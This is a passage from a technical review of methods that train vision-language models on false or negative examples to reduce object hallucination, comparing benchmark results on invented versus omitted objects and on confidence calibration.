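Xiao and colleagues avoided COCO and DOCCI images for training and used long captions from PixMo, the collection used to train the Molmo models. A text-only language model, Phi-4-14B, extracted phrases from each caption and changed one detail, such as making a car's chrome bumper yellow. Each original phrase and its altered version produced two questions, one with a true description and one with a false one, and each question had an accepted and a rejected answer. One image could yield up to eight such pairs.

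The false details in the tests went through a visual check, but no such check is described for the training data. One might have helped, since in one published example Phi-4 apparently misread the word "rare" and changed a caption's rare steak with a pink interior to a "common" steak with a gray interior.

LLaVA-1.6 was trained on 40,000 preference pairs, Qwen2.5-VL on 120,000 and the InternVL-3.5 models on 160,000. All used DPO with small LoRA matrices and made one pass through the data. Longer training brought the loss on held-out pairs close to zero but gave little or no benefit, and sometimes made other results worse. As in the calculation above, a loss that low means the scores of the preferred and rejected answers were very far apart, so the extra training was probably widening gaps that were already large enough.

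The table shows paired accuracy on FINER-CompreCap before and after training.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 25.3 → 48.4 | 13.0 → 38.4 | 7.6 → 24.2 | 15.3 → 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 69.2 → 71.4 | 62.5 → 67.0 | 30.1 → 38.3 | 28.9 → 34.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B (2025) | 75.0 → 77.1 | 72.5 → 78.9 | 49.8 → 64.1 | 23.5 → 34.2 |
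| InternVL-3.5-14B (2025) | 74.5 → 80.0 | 68.1 → 78.9 | 47.0 → 71.2 | 21.8 → 30.1 |

Scores also rose on every part of FINER-DOCCI, by 1.1 to 17.1 points. On relations in FINER-CompreCap, the trained 14B model overtook the untrained 38B version, which scored 66.8. On "what" questions it still scored far lower, at 30.1 compared with 50.9.

The training questions closely resemble the test questions. Both cover the same four kinds of question, and one of the five training templates is the test's own "Can you see ... in this image?" The wording of the false details may also help the model answer correctly. One test question asks about a woman "sitting beneath the feet of the ground", which no one would write in a real caption. A model trained on thousands of machine-altered phrases could learn to reject odd phrases like this one without using the image. That might explain some of the large gains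 on relations, but none of the reported experiments tests this by removing the image.

*FINER* also gives scores for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a later version of LRV-Instruction. It scored between 4.0% and 6.8% on the eight parts of the two tests, about what guessing would produce. These scores don't show that the LRV negatives were useless, because the underlying model is old and there is no score for the same model trained without them. Three other 13B models with different training against hallucination scored between 1.1% and 13.4%. Scores below 4% suggest that some of these models nearly always favoured one kind of answer or failed to give a letter as instructed.

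### SFT and DPO on the same questions

Xiao and colleagues then trained InternVL-3.5-8B in four ways, using either SFT or DPO and either the false questions alone or both true and false ones. Besides FINER-CompreCap, the table includes RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein's corrected version of POPE, and MMStar, a multiple-choice test of general abilities.

| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" | RePOPE | MMStar |
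|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 | 68.0 |
| SFT, false questions only | 47.4 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 38.7 | 69.1 | 61.7 |
| SFT, both | 37.5 | 49.5 | 55.2 | 18.9 | 92.2 | 63.3 |
| DPO, false questions only | 75.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 | 29.8 | 93.1 | 68.3 |
| DPO, both | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 | 68.3 |

(The scores for the untrained model and for DPO on both kinds differ by up to two points from those in the previous table, so differences of that size mean little.)

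SFT on false questions alone lowered RePOPE accuracy by 22 points, to 69.1%. The most likely reason is over-rejection, as with LRV-Instruction's all-negative mix. About 43% of RePOPE's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would score about 57%. If the trained model rejected every absent object, its score would mean it confirmed only about 28% of the present ones. Adding true questions raised accuracy to 92.2%, slightly above the model's score before SFT.

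The result for multiple objects is harder to explain. Adding true questions lowered the score further, from 47.4 to 37.5, when it should have helped there too. Both versions of SFT did raise the score on relations, and SFT on false questions alone gave the highest "what" score.

Xiao and colleagues don't establish why SFT did so badly on objects. One of several possible explanations is the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. They used $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for SFT, twenty times the $5 \times 10^{-6}$ they used for DPO. Such large steps could have damaged abilities the model already had, and the drop of five to six points on MMStar is consistent with that. They report no SFT run at a lower rate, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

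The answer format may also have contributed. The training answers are full sentences, most of which begin with "Yes" or "No". RePOPE requires exactly those words, but FINER requires a single letter and allows at most three tokens of output. A model that wrote "No, but" instead of "B" would be marked wrong even if its answer was correct. This would explain why SFT on both kinds did well on RePOPE and badly on FINER's object questions. However, scores rose on the relation questions, which use the same format.

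A third possible explanation for DPO's advantage is the loss itself. In a long FINER answer, most words are the same in the accepted and rejected versions, and much of SFT's training signal goes to reproducing them. DPO subtracts one version's log probability from the other's, so the shared words' contributions partly cancel. This leaves more of the training signal on "No" versus "Yes" and on the one detail that differs. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

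Research on topics other than hallucination gives the third explanation limited support. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained one copy of the text-only model Mistral-7B on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers. The final choice depended on the ratio of the probabilities that the two copies gave each option. During one phase of training, adding wrong answers raised accuracy much more than adding correct ones. Wrong answers marked as wrong can evidently carry useful information that SFT on accepted answers leaves out.

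*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compares SFT with DPO in small vision-language models. DPO did better than SFT even on data filtered to suit SFT, although the filtering narrowed the gap. This makes DPO's lead on FINER unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why SFT made the model there so much worse than it was before training. In LRV-Instruction, by contrast, SFT on negatives improved mPLUG-Owl on both "yes" and "no" questions.

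DPO on false questions alone raised RePOPE to 93.1, even though every one of its pairs that starts with "Yes" or "No" favours "No", which could have caused the same over-rejection as with SFT. With the small learning rate, training may have ended before the bias became large, though this too is conjecture. Adding true questions left RePOPE unchanged but raised the score on relations from 52.4 to 64.1. A general shift towards "No" can't easily explain the gain on relations, because the true questions reward "Yes". The gain suggests that the model became better at separating true descriptions from false ones, whether from the image or from the wording.

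### Training on one kind of question at a time

To see how far the training transfers, Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL-3.5-8B with DPO on each kind of question separately, always with 160,000 pairs.

| Training questions | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" | RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 25.5 | 91.5 |
| Objects | 78.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 28.7 | 93.5 |
| Attributes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 26.5 | 91.5 |
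| Relations | 69.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 24.1 | 91.4 |
| "What" questions | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 46.5 | 92.9 |
| All four | 76.5 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 36.1 | 93.1 |

Xiao and colleagues see evidence of a general ability to reject false details, since training on one kind often helped with others, but the transfer was uneven. Training on relations raised the relation score by 17 points but lowered the object score by five, and training on attributes lowered the object score by three. Neither improved the RePOPE score. Training on object questions gave the best results on both tests for absent objects, and training on the mixture did slightly worse.

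### Results on other tests

Tests that don't share FINER's format better show what the models learned. The table compares scores before and after DPO on all four kinds of question. AMBER's existence questions appear to be only about absent objects. HaloQuest requires free-form answers, which another model grades. One part of HaloQuest has questions with false premises, and another has questions that are hard to answer from the image.

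| Model | RePOPE | AMBER existence | HaloQuest, false premises | HaloQuest, visually difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 92.3 → 93.2 | 82.0 → 83.5 | 42.9 → 73.9 | 50.5 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.4 → 92.8 | 84.1 → 84.0 | 79.2 → 87.5 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 91.5 → 93.1 | 80.4 → 80.6 | 64.4 → 80.7 | 66.5 → 65.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 91.8 → 93.6 | 82.6 → 82.5 | 70.0 → 79.2 | 63.7 → 63.7 |

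The training clearly helped models challenge false premises, even in free-form answers, a very different format from FINER's multiple-choice questions. *FINER* also reports gains of 7 to 19 points on HaloQuest questions whose images don't contain enough information to answer them. The training didn't help with visually difficult questions, and on AMBER the three newer models became no better at rejecting a single absent object. These results look more like a greater readiness to question what the user says than better visual perception.

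On POPE's random setting, InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.7% with the original labels but rose from 95.4% to 95.9% with the corrected ones. If the model rejected at least as many absent objects as before, its recall on the original labels fell by at least 1.2 points. Some objects that those labels marked as present weren't in the images, so part of that apparent loss was an improvement. In the adversarial setting, accuracy rose by 1.6 points with the original labels and 2.4 points with the corrected ones.

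A few other scores fell slightly. LLaVA-1.6 lost 0.6 points on DASH, a test with unfamiliar photographs, while the three newer models gained 2.0 to 6.2. LLaVA-1.6 also lost 0.5 points on a test of relations between objects and 1.0 on AMBER's attribute questions, and InternVL-3.5-14B lost 0.4 on AMBER's relation questions. Average scores on six tests of general ability rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points, and the only individual loss was 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL on reading charts. DPO on negatives therefore doesn't seem to have made these models refuse ordinary questions.

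The models' descriptions changed less than their answers to questions. On AMBER's description task, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the three newer models. The share of present objects that these models mentioned rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points, so they didn't improve by leaving out more of what was there.

A comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) suggests that RLAIF-V's negatives work better than FINER's for free-form answers. Both are preference methods, but FINER trains on questions with false details, while RLAIF-V uses a model's judgments of which answers are better. On MMHal-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, RLAIF-V reduced the hallucination rate from 54% to 32%, while FINER's training reduced it only to 49%. FINER's training did better on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, raising accuracy from 74.7% to 82.3%, compared with 76.8% for RLAIF-V.

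## Experiments scored on image descriptions: invented objects and missed objects

Training on questions like "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" teaches a model how to answer when the prompt names an object, but a request for a description doesn't name one. The model generates the description token by token, and it can invent a refrigerator when the text so far is "Next to the stove stands a" and "refrigerator" is the most likely next word. "No" isn't a plausible continuation there, so making "no" more likely after yes-or-no questions doesn't directly prevent the error. The training helps only if it also changes how the model uses the image when generating descriptions.

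Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) with and without yes-or-no questions. About 20,000 pairs of correct and false descriptions lowered CHAIR$_s$, the share of descriptions with an invented object, from 50.0% to 43.6%. F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions hardly changed, going from 74.7 to 74.1. Adding 1,510 yes-or-no questions raised F1 to 83.4 but lowered CHAIR$_s$ only to 41.4%, a difference that could easily be chance on 500 images. Each kind of training mostly improved its own task. (There was one exception. A run with fewer descriptions and no yes-or-no questions reached an F1 of 79.8, which the paper doesn't explain.)

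### How a vaguer description gets a better score

Suppose annotators labelled five objects in the kitchen photograph: a stove, a sink, a cup, a bowl and a chair. The photograph still has no refrigerator. The table gives the scores for three possible descriptions.

| Description | Words | CHAIR$_i$ | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A kitchen with a stove, a sink and a refrigerator. A cup and a bowl stand on the counter." | 19 | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |
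| "A kitchen with a stove and a sink." | 8 | 0/2 = 0% | 2/5 = 40% |
| "A tidy, welcoming kitchen with a stove and a sink. Items on the counter add to the homely feel." | 19 | 0/2 = 0% | 2/5 = 40% |

The second and third descriptions get perfect CHAIR scores but mention half as many real objects as the first. A length check would detect the omissions in the second but not the third.

Repetition also lowers CHAIR$_i$, because the measure counts every mention. If the first description mentioned the stove three more times, its score would fall from 20% to 12.5%, though it would still mention the refrigerator. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less* (Lee, 2026) found that in descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B and four models trained from it, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated an object already in the same description. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR$_i$ of 14.4%, but 26.4% of the distinct objects it mentioned were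 invented.

### HALVA: swapping phrases in correct descriptions

To make training pairs for their HALVA models, Sarkar and colleagues had Gemini Vision Pro write correct descriptions of Visual Genome photographs from the images and their region captions. A language model then replaced objects, attributes, actions and places while keeping the rest of the text. For example, a young man skateboarding in a white shirt and blue jeans became a young woman rollerblading in a black dress and red sneakers. For about 9,000 examples, the replacements came from lists of things that often appear together. For another 11,000, the language model generated its own. The language model was given only the text, so a replacement could occasionally be something visible in the photograph.

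For each swapped phrase, the training compares the probability of the correct phrase, $P(c_i)$, with that of the false one, $P(h_i)$. Each probability is the product of the phrase's token probabilities, given the image, the instruction and the preceding text. With $N$ swapped phrases, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}$$

If the model gives "sink" a probability of 0.2 and the false "dishwasher" 0.4, HALVA's loss is 1.10. It falls to 0.69 when the two are equally likely, and to 0.05 when "sink" is 20 times as likely. With DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the odds had to grow by a factor of about ten trillion to reach a loss that low, so the gradient of HALVA's loss becomes small much sooner.

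This loss doesn't directly include words outside the swapped phrases or the token that ends the description. The correct and false versions also contain about the same number of details. The model therefore can't reduce the loss just by writing less, which may be why HALVA preserved object recall.

A second term penalises drifting away from the original model. At each position $j$ of a correct reference answer, it compares the frozen model's probability for every token $v$ in the vocabulary with the trained model's:

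$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_j \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid j)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid j)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid j)}$$

This follows the paper's code, since the printed formula includes only the reference answer's tokens. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_a + \alpha\mathcal{L}_d$, with $\alpha = 0.4$ for the 7B model. A much weaker penalty can damage descriptions. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one caption fell into an endless loop about a pink house, and another left out a man's tie and a girl's dress, which the model with $\alpha = 0.4$ mentioned.

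Sarkar and colleagues compare HALVA with two other ways of training LLaVA-1.5-7B. HA-DPO applies DPO to whole descriptions, with hallucinations inserted into the rejected ones. EOS trains the model to end its descriptions sooner and uses no negative instances.

| Measure | Original | HALVA | HA-DPO | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR$_i$ | 15.4 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| CHAIR$_s$ | 50.0 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
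| Average length | 100.6 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 79.7 |
| AMBER, invented objects | 7.8 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| AMBER, object recall | 51.0 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 49.1 |
| AMBER, yes-or-no F1 | 74.7 | 83.4 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| POPE, F1 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 86.0 |

Only the model trained with HALVA mentioned more of the real objects than the original model. The gain may be smaller than two points, because the original model's score of 51.0 comes from AMBER's developers, and Lee measured 51.8 for the same model. HALVA also raised recall slightly on LLaVA-1.5-13B (51.9 to 52.6) and VILA-1.5-13B (63.3 to 63.9). All these recall figures were measured on AMBER. Sarkar and colleagues don't report recall on the COCO images they used for CHAIR.

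HALVA significantly improved the 7B model's CHAIR$_s$ score but made its descriptions 8% shorter, almost as large a drop as with HA-DPO. Sarkar and colleagues say that HALVA keeps descriptions as long as before, but their examples are the two 13B models, whose CHAIR$_s$ scores fell by only 1.8 and 3.0 points. Neither improvement was significant by the paper's own test.

The yes-or-no results are also mixed. On AMBER's questions about absent objects, F1 rose from 83.3 to 93.3. On questions about relations, F1 fell from 65.6 to 63.1, and on POPE it fell by about a point. Sarkar and colleagues reached 87.1 on POPE by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.005. They don't report description scores for that setting, although its penalty is even weaker than the one that damaged the captions above.

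HA-DPO trained on HALVA's pairs had a CHAIR$_i$ of 14.6, compared with 11.7 for HALVA. The two used the same pairs, so HALVA's phrase-level loss and its penalty seem to matter. How preference pairs are built can also affect the length of descriptions. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), one method shortened descriptions by more than 70%, while inserting hallucinations into finished descriptions kept them closer to their original length.

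### Misleading text and false captions earlier in training

HALVA corrects a finished model. Two other methods add false material during the original training.

*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) describes retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B with misleading text between the image and the question. GPT-4o used the image, question and answer from each of 160,000 examples to write a plausible passage that pointed to a wrong answer. One question about the colour of brown and white cows followed a statement that dairy cattle often have black and white patches. The target was still the correct answer, and the loss didn't cover the misleading passage. The main version included a warning that the passage was wrong. Versions 2 and 3 left out the warning, and version 3 also left out an instruction to examine the image.

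| Training text | CHAIR$_s$ | CHAIR$_i$ | Average length | Recall of details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 15.0 | 100 | 45.8 |
| Misleading, with warning | 36.1 | 10.4 | 89 | 46.5 |
| Misleading, version 2 | 33.6 | 10.2 | 82 | 46.0 |
| Misleading, version 3 | 32.3 | 10.6 | 78 | 46.1 |
| Random, with warning | 52.4 | 15.0 | 99 | 45.6 |

Random text left CHAIR$_i$ unchanged, so the misleading content evidently mattered. Removing the hints shortened the descriptions and lowered CHAIR$_s$ further, but CHAIR$_i$ stayed at about 10%. CHAIR$_s$ therefore probably fell further because each description mentioned fewer objects, not because a smaller share of the mentions were false.

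The recall in the last column covers attributes and relations as well as objects, so it doesn't show whether the model missed more objects. GPT-4o broke each description into these parts and compared them with a detailed human caption. This kind of recall can rise while object recall falls. RLAIF-V, a preference-trained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 47.2 on it, above the original model's 45.8, but Lee found that RLAIF-V's object recall on COCO was 12 points below the original's. A model could produce both results by describing fewer objects in more detail. *PerturboLLaVA* doesn't report object recall on its CHAIR images.

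Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model*, used false captions in a different way. Their method, HACL, adds a second loss to the stage that trains LLaVA's connector. GPT-4 rewrote each caption with false details, so that a white bus became a red one with polka dots. The language model then turned the image, the correct caption and the false caption into single vectors $v$, $t$ and $h$. With $f$ as a measure of similarity, the loss for image $i$ is:

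$$-\log\frac{f(v_i,t_i)}{f(v_i,t_i)+f(v_i,h_i)+\sum_{k\neq i} f(v_i,t_k)}$$

This loss falls as the image's vector moves closer to the correct caption's vector and away from those of the false caption and other images' captions. It affects the choice of words in a description only indirectly, if at all.

Jiang and colleagues report no CHAIR score, object recall or length for descriptions, even though they warn that LRV-Instruction's short answers could make a model's descriptions less detailed. The *Appendix for Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) shows example outputs, including one in which the original LLaVA invented bicycles, but a few examples can't establish how often a model invents objects.

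On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open-ended questions, HACL reduced the hallucination rate from 76% to 62% for LLaVA-7B and from 52% to 50% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE's random setting, the share of absent objects that LLaVA-7B correctly rejected rose from 3% to 88%, but the share of present objects it confirmed fell from 99% to 77%. LLaVA-1.5-7B had no such trade-off, and its recall rose from 78.9% to 80.6%. Contrastive training alone raised LLaVA-7B's average F1 on POPE from 66.5 to 69.2, and adding the false captions raised it to 78.3.

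### How much early stopping can explain

Invented objects tend to appear late in a description, so a model can avoid many of them by stopping early. Lee tested how much of the improvement from preference training a model could get just by stopping early, using four trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, HA-DPO, was trained on deliberately inserted hallucinations. The other three learn from feedback on answers: RLAIF-V from AI judgments, CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on CHAIR, and CSR from the model's own scores combined with CLIP's.

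Lee took the original model and added a constant $b$ to the score of the token that ends the description. If the model always picks the likeliest token, it writes its usual description but stops at the first step $t$ where

$$\ell_t(\text{end}) + b \;\geq\; \max_{v \neq \text{end}} \ell_t(v)$$

Here $\ell_t(v)$ is the log probability of token $v$. The result is the original description with its ending cut off. Lee chose $b$ so that the shortened descriptions matched each trained model in object recall. The third column below is calculated from the reported differences.

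| Model | CHAIR$_i$ | CHAIR$_i$ of the original, stopped at the same recall | Object recall | Distinct objects per description | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | – | 80.5 | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 7.6 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 6.3 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 6.8 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 10.6 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 84 |

Early stopping reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On another 500 COCO images, it reproduced 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO did slightly worse than the original model's shortened descriptions, but the difference is within the margin of error. Comparing models at equal length would not have shown most of this effect, because RLAIF-V wrote slightly more words than the original model while mentioning a third fewer objects, as in the vaguer kitchen description.

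Stopping early explains little of the trained models' lost recall, though. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer descriptions, they recovered only 2% to 9% of it, and at least 94% of the added object mentions were repeats. These three models left out 3% to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the original model's list, but 36% to 51% of those in the last third. This pattern resembles a stricter threshold on a yes-or-no test. The models still mention the obvious objects but seem to need more evidence before they mention the others.

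Methods that don't use negative instances show the same trade-off. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes an intervention that reduced invented objects but cut the average description from 61 words to 30. Object recall dropped by eight points, to 70%.

### Changing the weight of each training word

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, tried to reduce hallucination without shortening descriptions. They added no negative instances. Instead, they measured how much each token $y$ in ordinary training answers depended on the image, by comparing its probability with the clear image and with a very noisy copy:

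$$d(y) = \frac{p_{\text{clear}}(y) - p_{\text{noisy}}(y)}{\max\bigl(p_{\text{clear}}(y),\,p_{\text{noisy}}(y)\bigr)}$$

A word with a probability of 0.8 for the clear image and 0.2 for the noisy one has $d = 0.75$. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, $d = -0.5$. The main method gives more weight in the loss to tokens with a negative $d$, which are mostly words that don't name objects. The change is mild, since at the default setting no token can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another.

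Shen and colleagues trained four models from 2023 and 2024, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They trained one of these, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on two datasets, which gave five comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. CHAIR$_s$ fell in all five, by 3.0 to 8.2 points. Description length stayed within about 1% in four comparisons and fell by 5% in the fifth. The models still tended to mention slightly fewer real objects, with object recall falling by 0.7 to 1.9 points in four comparisons and rising by 0.1 in the other.

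The size of the benefit is uncertain because each result comes from a single run. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues removed a random 10% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's training data, which lowered CHAIR$_s$ from 57.0 to 52.8. Removing a random 20% lowered it to 50.4. Reweighting on the full dataset gave 48.8, not much better than removing data at random.

They also tried the reverse, giving more weight to tokens that depend on the image. They say this raises both recall and hallucination. Recall rose in all five comparisons, but CHAIR$_s$ rose in two and fell in three.

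### How often fewer inventions meant more omissions

The table compares each method with the model before training, except *PerturboLLaVA*, which is compared with the standard LLaVA-1.5-7B. Recall comes from AMBER or COCO, as marked, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable.

| Method and model | CHAIR$_i$, points | Object recall, points | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With deliberately false text** | | | |
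| HALVA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.7 | +2.0 (AMBER) | −8% |
| HALVA, LLaVA-1.5-13B | −0.2 | +0.7 (AMBER) | −3% |
| HALVA, VILA-1.5-13B | −0.8 | +0.6 (AMBER) | Unchanged |
| HA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B, measured by Sarkar and colleagues | −4.4 | −1.2 (AMBER) | −10% |
| HA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B, measured by Lee | −2.3 | −4.3 (COCO) | −7% |
| *PerturboLLaVA*, LLaVA-1.5-7B | −4.6 | Not reported | −11% |
| HACL, all models | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
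| **Other training** | | | |
| RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | −8.9 to −11.0 | −12.1 to −15.4 (COCO) | −16% to +4% |
| EOS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.1 | −1.9 (AMBER) | −21% |
| Token reweighting, further training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | −1.4 | −2.2 (COCO) | −3% |

Seven of these nine methods have a measure of object recall. Six of the seven reduced invented objects but also led models to mention fewer real ones, and HALVA is the exception. Among the four methods that use deliberately false text, one lowered recall, one raised it, and the effect of the other two is unknown. FINER's training also avoided a loss of recall in its three newer models.

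Omissions are therefore common but not inevitable. However, the largest reductions in CHAIR$_i$ came with the largest losses of recall, while HALVA improved recall but reduced CHAIR$_i$ by less than four points. Lee compared methods at equal recall on COCO but didn't include HALVA, so that comparison doesn't show whether HALVA also keeps its advantage there.

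## Measurements of confidence before and after training

Training on absent objects changes how often a model answers "yes" and how many objects it mentions, but neither count measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) does, but no published study appears to report it before and after training for plain absent-object questions such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" The closest evidence comes from untuned models and other kinds of training, and it mixes two different quantities, both called confidence.

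### Answer probabilities and stated confidence

The two measures of confidence are the probability that the output layer assigns to the answer and stated confidence, the number the model generates when prompted to rate its certainty. Because stated confidence is generated text, it can differ from the probability. For example, a model can output "95%" for an answer to which it assigned a probability of 0.6.

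*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of confidence on POPE's adversarial setting. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.70 for InternVL2-8B (2024) but 0.11 for Qwen2-VL-7B (2024). A result about one kind may therefore not hold for the other.

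*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering usually makes answer probabilities less well calibrated. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200 with reasoning. One likely reason is that the reasoning already contains the answer, so the final token only repeats it.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) measured AUROC on POPE using answer probabilities. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B (2024) and Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) were both right 88% of the time, but LLaVA-NeXT's AUROC was 0.853 and Qwen3-VL's was 0.544, which means Qwen3-VL's probabilities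 were almost no help in identifying its errors.

Calibration error and AUROC can also change separately. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun (2026) rescaled models' confidence after training. This lowered calibration error but left AUROC the same, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers when ranked by confidence.

Splitting ECE by the true answer can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose 80% of the true answers are "yes" and a model always says "yes" with 80% confidence. Its overall ECE is 0, but the split gives 0.20 for "yes" questions and 0.80 for "no" questions. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) used answer probabilities to test Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about common ground between two people in a dialogue about maps. With both maps as input, ECE was 0.174 overall, 0.094 when the true answer was "yes" and 0.403 when it was "no".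 The higher ECE on "no" questions is therefore not enough to show severe overconfidence on them. Splitting by the model's own answer avoids this problem.

### How overconfident untuned models are

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, surveyed the stated confidence of commercial and open models. The table gives accuracy and ECE for four of these models on tests of university-level subjects (MMMU-Pro), facts (Visual SimpleQA) and mathematics.

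| Model | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7%, 0.047 | 73.6%, 0.085 | 50.0%, 0.242 | 56.0%, 0.111 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0%, 0.321 | 67.1%, 0.275 | 47.9%, 0.485 | 43.0%, 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8%, 0.392 | 49.6%, 0.371 | 49.9%, 0.466 | 40.8%, 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7%, 0.496 | 32.2%, 0.252 | 45.5%, 0.418 | 24.9%, 0.660 |

Except for those that reason with images, such as o3, most models had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25 on most tests, and their calibration curves show overconfidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only a quarter of the MathVision questions right, but its average stated confidence was about 91% if it was overconfident throughout the test. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in ECE between models, since o3 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate on MathVista but o3's ECE was half as large.

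Models were also worse calibrated when information came as an image. On problems that Xuan and colleagues presented both ways, GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.216 with images and 0.131 with text.

*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, shows a similar difference between models. GPT-4.1 stated an average confidence of 97% and had an ECE of 0.482, while o3 stated 57% and had an ECE of 0.177. But o3 seems to have been underconfident, unlike GPT-4.1. It was the most accurate model, so its accuracy was higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, which was at least 59%. Gemini stated 93% with an ECE of 0.338, and average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

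None of the main tests in the survey has questions about whether an object is present, and their questions are much harder than POPE's. A model that gets 90% of POPE's questions right can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average, so the large confidence errors in the survey don't apply to its POPE answers.

### Before and after ordinary instruction tuning

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, come closest to the missing measurement. They compared answer probabilities before and after the stage in which models learn to follow instructions about images. These are their results on MMBench, a multiple-choice test:

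| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 54.2% → 74.1% | 44.8% → 75.7% | 0.118 → 0.075 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 63.6% → 74.1% | 42.3% → 83.6% | 0.235 → 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL (2023) | 74.2% → 76.2% | 60.4% → 75.5% | 0.137 → 0.079 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all three models, but LLaVA-1.5-13B went from 21 points underconfident to nearly 10 points overconfident. On other tests, ECE fell more often than it rose. Instruction tuning evidently doesn't always damage calibration, but the tuning data mix many kinds of tasks, so these results can't show the effect of training on absent objects.

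### CSP: hiding an object by degrees

Zhao and colleagues (not the team that developed *SVIT*) trained models to state lower confidence when an object is harder to see. Their method, Confidence Calibration through Semantic Perturbation (CSP), starts with questions and answers from the RLAIF-V dataset. For each pair, a small language model picks out the key object, such as a steak on a plate. Grounding DINO then draws a box around the object, and the segmentation model SAM traces its outline.

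The method then draws a target confidence $c$ between 0% and 100%, which sets the number of noise steps:

$$T_c = \left\lfloor T_{\max}\left(1-\frac{c}{100}\right)\right\rfloor$$

Each step shrinks the previous pixel values slightly and adds random noise:

$$v_t \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;v_{t-1},\;\gamma I\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of a step. Only the pixels inside the outline change, so the plate stays clear while the steak disappears. Noise decreases from its maximum at 0% to none at 100%.

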